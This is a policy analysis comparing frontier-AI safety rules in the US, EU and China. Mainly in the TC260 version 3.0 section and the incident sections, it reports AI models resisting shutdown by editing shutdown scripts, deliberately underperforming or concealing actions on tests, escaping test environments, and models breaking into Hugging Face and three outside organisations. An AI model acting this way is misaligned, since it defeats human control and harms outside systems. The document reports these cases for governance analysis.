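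In exchange, the new policy requires Anthropic to publish far more, including a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals against which it will grade itself. If a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly.

### The threshold for automated research

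The new arrangement faced its first serious test in the autumn of 2026. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI to help double the pace of progress in AI capabilities, which the policy defines as two years' worth of progress in one year. If a normal year makes training nine times as effective, through threefold gains in both computing power and algorithms, a year at double the pace would make it 81 times as effective.

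In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR examined a fuller private version and agreed, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

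On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, the company had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to count expected progress. But as Zinner points out, Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for readers to judge the decision.

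Before 2026, reaching a threshold required the company to apply the matching safeguards or stop. Its current plans include logging all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and testing its safeguards more rigorously, but none of these measures automatically stops work on the next model.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, which Eadicicco (2026) describes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* as a way to let safety measures keep up. The company's policy had always allowed it to do this, but no rule required the pause, so Anthropic can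 also decide by itself when to end it.

### California's SB 53

California was the first state to turn these practices into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

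The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
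- carried out a cyberattack, or committed what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is much lower than the companies' own. OpenAI's framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and states in a footnote that it addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents. An accident that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under Californian law but fall well short of the harm described in either company's policy.

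California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

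The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses its thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles risks from its internal use of a model. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that amendments limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. The theft of a model's weights, for instance, counts only if it leads to death or injury. But a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even when nobody is hurt. The developer doesn't have to report deception in a test designed to provoke it.

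SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds. If a large developer breaks its own framework or makes false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a company can still weaken the commitments in its framework if it publishes and explains the change, so SB 53 would not have prevented a revision like Anthropic's.

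Companies can also put their legal promises in a different document from their best-known promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The new framework applies parts of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the company says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. A regulator could probably enforce the new framework more easily than those further practices.

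### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

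Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments followed in early 2026 and made the act similar to California's law, including in its definition of catastrophic risk. They removed the ban on deployment and reduced the penalties, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
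|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Closely follows California |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
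| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Even the highest of these penalties is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The public record of a violation might harm the company more, especially if customers or investors had relied on its promises. Neither state can refuse permission for a release under these laws, whereas in China a company must complete its filing before launching a public chatbot.

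The laws also do not cover some developers. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need further legislation.

### What these documents leave out

The three requests used to test the Chinese standard's list of risks produce very different results under these frameworks and laws. A slogan for Taiwan's independence falls outside all of them, as does almost any other political statement. OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 tracked persuasion as a possible source of severe harm, but the 2025 version moved it to the company's ordinary rules on model behaviour and use.

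The central case in the American documents is instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, which the Chinese list covers only indirectly. The companies try to measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. California's law similarly exempts risks from information that is already public in substantially the same form. A model that repeats a textbook is therefore less concerning than one that can explain why an experiment keeps failing.

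It is harder to say which rules cover the self-copying agent. The first version of Anthropic's policy included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but in October 2024 the company decided that these abilities alone did not justify ASL-3 protections. Its current policy focuses on models that have wide access to sensitive systems and could sabotage them, for example by influencing how their successors are trained. Under SB 53, the agent's escape would count as an incident if it led to death or injury, or if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The developer would probably not have to report an agent that openly copied itself to a rented computer and harmed nobody.

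These documents contain almost nothing about data protection. Their security provisions mostly cover preventing the theft of model weights, not keeping users' conversations private or obtaining consent to train on personal information. They also omit ordinary unreliability. A chatbot that invents train times or gives bad medical advice could harm many people one at a time without meeting the definition of a catastrophe, which requires a single incident. Other American laws deal with privacy and consumer protection, and Anthropic states that it covers other risks in its usage policy and its research on social effects.

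### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). One prominent proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents. Two Republican representatives introduced it in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Its stated aims included avoiding a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

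*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious federal proposals that existed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

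For now, federal oversight rests mainly on voluntary arrangements. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

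These companies may be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, an American developer may already need the government's informal consent to release its most advanced models, though no statute sets out the tests it must pass or how it could appeal.

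## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

California and New York require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act goes further by making the safety work itself a legal duty. According to CSET's summary of Article 55, providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models with physical security and cybersecurity.

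The code of practice explains how to do this in separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, while the third is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. The third chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments in 40 pages. The nine people named as the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs are independent experts, whereas more than half of the organisations that drafted China's basic security standard are companies.

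Like the Chinese standard, the safety and security chapter is a voluntary text backed by a legal duty. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for showing compliance, but the chapter itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A harmonised standard, which Europe's standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would carry more weight because the law presumes that a provider who follows one complies. Legally, the code is closer to TC260's 2024 technical document, which is also a stopgap.

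### Which models carry systemic risk

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models. This definition is broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk because it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

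High-impact capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 uses the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a tenth of California's threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold.

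Efficient models can stay below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, it needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, although it was one of the strongest open-weight models of its time. The Commission can still designate such a model as carrying systemic risk, considering factors such as how many people use it. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not carry systemic risk.

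### From a list of risks to a release

A developer that has signed the code must have a safety framework in place at least two weeks before releasing a new model in Europe. Like the companies' own policies, the framework contains thresholds and matching safeguards, but the developer must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest threshold its models have reached so far. Zhang and colleagues value these forecasts because they let authorities plan their response in advance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives the unredacted framework.

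The company then identifies the risks. It must always examine the four that the code specifies, and it must look for others, starting from the broad categories in the AI Act's definition. It must also write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

For each specified risk, the company sets "systemic risk tiers", the code's term for capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. A biological tier might be reached when novices using the model complete a laboratory procedure much more often than novices using only the internet. The company chooses its own tiers, as in California, but it must justify them to the AI Office by explaining how they keep the risk acceptable.

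The next step is evaluation. Testers must try to draw out as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most risks. The company must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

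The company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for anything the tests may have missed. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, because the code makes no exception for a company whose competitors are careless. A company could try to write such an exception into its own criteria, but it would have to defend it to the AI Office.

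Some of the code's safeguards would be familiar to a Chinese provider, such as filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse. But the company must also show that these safeguards withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning meant to remove the model's refusals, a test the Chinese standard does not include.

The company must also protect the model's weights against insiders and outside attackers. The code describes the outside attackers as comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The insiders include the model itself, so the company must run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop it from copying itself elsewhere. These security duties do not apply if a more capable model's weights are already public, and they end once the company publishes its own model's weights.

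By the day of release, the company must give the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, with the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can submit the full report up to 15 business days later. Unlike a provider in China, the company doesn't have to wait for approval.

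After release, the company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and must usually give outside evaluators free access for further testing. It cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The code also assigns responsibilities within the company. The executive who monitors risk, for example, should not also run research or product development. The European Commission's October study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a detailed checklist for dividing these roles and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

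Most of the code's numbers concern deadlines, access and security rather than the model's behaviour, so the AI Office has to judge whether a company's argument is good enough. This approach suits risks for which nobody can yet set a pass mark, but it requires much more expertise from the regulator than checking a qualified rate does.

### The four specified risks

The code describes the four risks as follows:

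- **CBRN** covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, especially if a model makes it much easier for an attacker to start or greatly increases the damage an attack could do.
- **Loss of control** may result from deception, self-replication or a model's resistance to having its goals changed, among other causes.
- **Cyber offence** covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. A model might find flaws in software, write the code to exploit them or let one attacker strike many targets at once.
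- **Harmful manipulation** means strategically distorting what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

The first three risks closely match those in the American companies' frameworks and California's law, but the fourth, manipulation, does not. OpenAI, for example, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but it has signed the code, so it must still assess manipulation for models covered by the European rules.

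### Manipulation and forbidden content

Harmful manipulation and the Chinese ban on content that incites separatism or subversion both concern a model's influence on politics, but the Chinese standard classifies an answer by what it contains. A slogan for Taiwan's independence violates the standard even if the user asked for it, nobody else reads it and it persuades no one.

The European definition of manipulation depends on the method and scale of the influence. A model that writes one slogan for Catalan independence on request is not manipulating anyone. If agents built on that model posed as neighbours and held tailored conversations with a million voters, they would probably meet the definition, even if everything they said was lawful, and whichever side they supported, including the government's.

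Testing for manipulation also requires more than checking answers for forbidden content. A company could measure how much talking with the model changes people's beliefs compared with ordinary reading, and whether participants notice. Such studies are slow, and laboratory volunteers may behave differently from voters.

The European definition still leaves room for political judgement, because evaluators must distinguish legitimate persuasion from distortion. Election campaigns, for example, also target large populations with personalised messages. A regulator could use the term against ideas it disliked, but it would have to show more than the presence of a forbidden opinion.

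Elsewhere, the code requires companies looking for further systemic risks to consider examples that include illegal, hateful, radicalising or false content, as well as discrimination and threats to privacy. These count as systemic only if they meet the AI Act's definition, so a single abusive answer would not count. The code also lists discriminatory bias, unreliability and a tendency to invent facts as possible sources of larger risks, but sets no limit on any of them.

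### Serious incidents

For each kind of serious incident, the code sets a deadline for the company's first report. The period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, even indirectly.

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
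| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. It must then send a final report, including an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of the resolution. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

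The Chinese standard does not cover the self-copying agent, and California covers it only in some circumstances. Under the European code, the agent fits the second row if it takes a model's weights out of secure storage. The company would probably have to report this within five days, even if nobody was hurt. An agent that copied an open-weight model would be harder to classify, because those weights are already public.

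Two incidents in 2026 tested these rules. In one of them, in July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and told the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

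According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a second, later security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. But the AI Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, and the code's short deadlines are of little use if a company can decide that a breach was not serious.

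### Content, personal data and labels

The code can leave out most rules on everyday content and data protection because other European laws cover them. Its introduction describes the safety and security chapter as one part of EU law that other EU laws complement.

| Subject | Main European law | Main enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content online | Digital Services Act, alongside national law | Commission for the largest platforms, national authorities for others |
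| Personal data | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | National data protection authorities |
| Labels and disclosure | Article 50 of the AI Act | National authorities and the AI Office |
| Copyright in training data | Copyright law and Article 53 of the AI Act | Courts and the AI Office |
| Systemic risk from models | Article 55 of the AI Act | AI Office |

Other EU and national laws define what content is illegal, and the Digital Services Act sets out what online services must do about it, for example when a user reports a post. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections. The AI Act gives this term a different meaning. Lawmakers designed the Digital Services Act for services that host or find other people's content, so it fits a stand-alone chatbot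 less well.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, both to train a model and to run a service. Regulators can also use it to stop a chatbot from operating. In January 2025, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous its models were.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that build AI systems to put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video, and organisations that use the systems to clearly disclose deepfakes, according to 第一财经. Systems already on the market on 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate code of practice on labelling.

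The AI Act has also moved slightly closer to content control. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers a narrow class of systems and does not extend to political speech.

China also has separate laws, including one on personal information and, since September 2025, rules on labelling generated content. But its basic security standard covers content, personal data, copyright and ordinary security in a single assessment before launch. A Chinese provider therefore has one main checklist, while a European provider may answer to several regulators at different times. The European arrangement makes it easier for specialists to concentrate on dangerous capabilities, but it may leave no regulator clearly responsible for a problem that falls between two laws.

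The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chaired, divides the subject in a similar way (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and omits bias, privacy and copyright, which were in the previous year's edition.

### Signatories, delays and standards

The Commission lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list, although Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its former name. The AI Act still applies to these companies if they offer models in the EU. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August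 2025 into compliance.

The main delays are to the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Amendments known as the AI omnibus have postponed these rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was slow progress on harmonised standards. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems, but they missed the original 2025 deadline. The request did not cover systemic risk from general-purpose models, for which providers still use the code.

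### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes and order a company to withdraw a model from the market. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a large developer, 3 percent of turnover would far exceed the $1 million per violation that California can seek. But a few days before the powers took effect, the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

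The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

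Some lawyers argue that the AI Office cannot act on such cases, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the European rules would be weakest while a company is still testing its most capable model. The code's duties begin during development, so a company that signed it may have promised more than the office can enforce. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test meets that description once the model breaks into another company's systems.

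By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, which include how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to use the full range of penalties. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

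## Catastrophic risk in Chinese standards guidance, 2024 to 2026

The European Union legally requires developers of the most advanced models to examine whether a model could help with weapons or escape human control. Chinese officials have written about the same dangers since 2024, but mostly in non-binding guidance, although one sentence from February 2024 came closer to being a rule.

### The long-term risk clause

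TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), which preceded the basic security standard, required providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI and be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. Providers also had to focus on dangers such as the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. This was early for any official document, since Anthropic had published the first frontier safety framework only five months before.

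The clause uses "shall", which marks a requirement in Chinese standards, while "should" marks a recommendation. A provider that ignored long-term risks was therefore breaking a rule on paper, but the required safety assessment did not cover that rule. The clause was the last paragraph of chapter 4, on general provisions, and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8. For each provision in those chapters, the provider had to record "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". The report it submitted when filing therefore had to include a result on whether users could turn off training on their conversations, but did not have to include one on biological weapons.

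Nothing else in the document gave the clause practical effect. The 31 listed risks did not include weapons or self-replication, so providers did not have to write test questions about them. A provider could probably have complied by asking an employee to follow the subject. A regulator could have cited the clause against a careless provider, but the provider would have had little idea beforehand what the clause required.

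The clause on long-term risks lasted less than three months. On 17 May 2024, TC260 posted a draft of the national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), in the name of the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). The draft doesn't mention long-term risks. Chapter 4 describes the standard as a baseline for the key issues that services "currently face", such as cybersecurity, data security and the protection of personal information. The final standard of April 2025 doesn't mention long-term risks either.

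The drafters kept the 31 risks and the 90 percent pass mark for answers. They also kept a duty to assess whether a provider's supply of chips, software and computing power was likely to continue, so catastrophic risk was the only strategic concern they dropped.

### Why the clause disappeared

The draft gives no reason for the change, but a plausible one is that nobody could test the clause. The national standard sets many sample sizes and pass marks, and an assessor can't easily score whether a company has paid close attention to something. Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing, which CSET lists third among the February document's drafters, seems to have found the subject hard to define. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that experts at the laboratory called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" in a later commentary.

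The difficulty of testing may explain why the clause did not become a proper requirement, but it does not fully explain why the drafters removed it. The clause had never been part of the assessment, so they could have moved it to the new overview without inventing a test. They also kept other vague wording, including the rule that providers must combine foreign and domestic training data "reasonably".

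Alternatively, TC260 may have been moving the subject to other documents. The committee published the first version of its Governance Framework less than four months after the draft, and in January 2025 it proposed standards on loss of control. The timing alone cannot show that the drafters had planned the move in May. The move also reduced a requirement, however weak, to advice.

The evidence that officials considered these risks a low priority is more indirect. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely to happen soon. The think tank's report came later than the draft and from a different organisation, and its ranking applies to loss of control, not to weapons. But the draft's focus on problems that services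 "currently face" is consistent with the same reasoning.

That phrase is the best clue in the text itself, and it suggests that the drafters narrowed the standard to problems that public chatbots already had. An official who took catastrophic risks seriously could have supported this because a test for launching a chatbot seemed the wrong place to address them. If that was the reasoning, it matters a great deal whether China addressed those risks elsewhere.

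### The first two versions of the Governance Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, released on 9 September 2024, was the first attempt to address catastrophic risk in Chinese standards guidance. It listed catastrophic risks among many ordinary ones. The risk table in DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) puts the misuse of "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, next to the use of AI in ordinary crime. The risk that AI might become uncontrollable comes under ethics, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described the framework's coverage as "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", which is fair compared with the basic security standard. But version 1.0 did not grade the risks by severity, so a regulator could not tell from it whether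 an uncontrollable AI deserved more attention than a biased one.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and went into much more detail about weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes its passage on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. The framework warned that terrorists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. One proposed countermeasure was to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of the training set. That could reduce what a model learns in training, but it would not stop the model from retrieving a dangerous document later.

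Version 2.0 warned that open-weight models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models" of their own. It proposed strengthening the assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer point out that this response is unsatisfying. Assessing how flaws spread by accident would not stop a criminal who deliberately removes a model's refusals.

The second version also included a set of principles for trustworthy AI, beginning with human control. Under this principle, people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should provide circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes. CSET's list of the main drafters of the February 2024 document also includes a Hong Yanqing, and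 the institute was one of the drafting organisations. If this is the same person, a drafter of the earlier document, which had a clause on long-term risk, welcomed the subject's return.

The last major change was a system that graded risks on five levels, according to how intelligent the AI was, what people used it for and how widely they used it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* counts this among the main differences from version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer found it rather high-level and bureaucratic, but it at least gave regulators in different industries a common starting point.

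### Version 3.0 on self-improvement and catastrophe

TC260 released the third version in Jinan on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The CAC guided the work. Contributors included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, as well as companies and research institutes, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The official text has 48 pages in Chinese, followed by an English version whose headings translate *anquan* as "safety".

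The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or help build better successors. It describes AI as already showing a self-accelerating trend of this kind. It also calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

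Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns much the same possibility. Unlike that threshold, the Chinese preface includes no way to measure progress and assigns no tasks. But it treats self-improvement as already under way, whereas the heading in version 1.0 placed uncontrollable AI in the future.

The framework's opening statement of principles calls for active research into "consensus norms" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险), but it does not define these risks or assign the research to anyone. The same sentence makes AI innovation and development the "first priority" and preventing safety risks the starting point and goal. This wording can support either caution or speed, probably by design.

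Some of the later principles are firmer. One calls for prompt measures against risks to national security or to human survival and development. Another, headed "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" in the official English, calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. It cites agents that behave uncontrollably as an example of a prominent risk.

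TC260 also wants countries to coordinate their rules and standards through bodies such as the World AI Cooperation Organization. It may therefore intend the norms on catastrophic risk for diplomats as much as for Chinese companies.

### Models that deceive testers or resist shutdown

Version 3.0 describes more concretely how models might behave in ways their developers did not intend. To complete a task, a model might obtain system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safety protections, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 lists such behaviour among the risks inherent in models and covers technical countermeasures to these risks in a separate chapter.

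A box in the text gives three examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports without naming the models or companies:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, escaped from it and broke into real outside systems.

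The last example closely resembles an incident two months earlier, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If the drafters based the example on that incident, they had been following incidents at American laboratories and took them seriously enough to add them to official guidance within weeks.

According to the box, such behaviour could make safety limits fail and let models evade human intervention. It also makes safety tests less reliable, because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during the test. China's own assessments have this problem too, since a model that gave acceptable political answers during the assessment and different ones afterwards would pass.

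Another section applies the same concern to cyberattacks. An agent working towards a legitimate goal might break the rules and attack another system on its own initiative, in severe cases causing a large-scale incident without warning. According to a second box, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and broken out of test environments. TC260 also expects AI to let people with little expertise launch complex attacks using instructions in ordinary language, and expects defences built on fixed rules to fall behind.

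The text is more even-handed about open-weight models than version 2.0, which warned about criminals. It says that users can remove or weaken an open-weight model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot fix every copy. It also says that one company alone designs a closed model's safety mechanisms, and that outsiders cannot easily audit them. Both descriptions are accurate, but an outside audit could reduce the problem with closed models, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

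The basic security standard does not cover self-copying agents, but they would fit version 3.0 fairly well. An agent that took over an outside computer without permission would be acquiring resources just as TC260 describes. As under California's law, the case would be less clear if the agent's owner had rented the computer and given the agent access.

### What stands beside these risks

The framework covers many risks besides severe ones. It lists them by part of the AI system, from models and algorithms to data, hardware, and uses, so unrelated risks often appear next to each other.

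| Part of version 3.0 | A risk that could become severe | Some of the risks listed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Deceiving testers, hiding abilities or refusing instructions | Invented facts; attacks that make a model produce illegal information |
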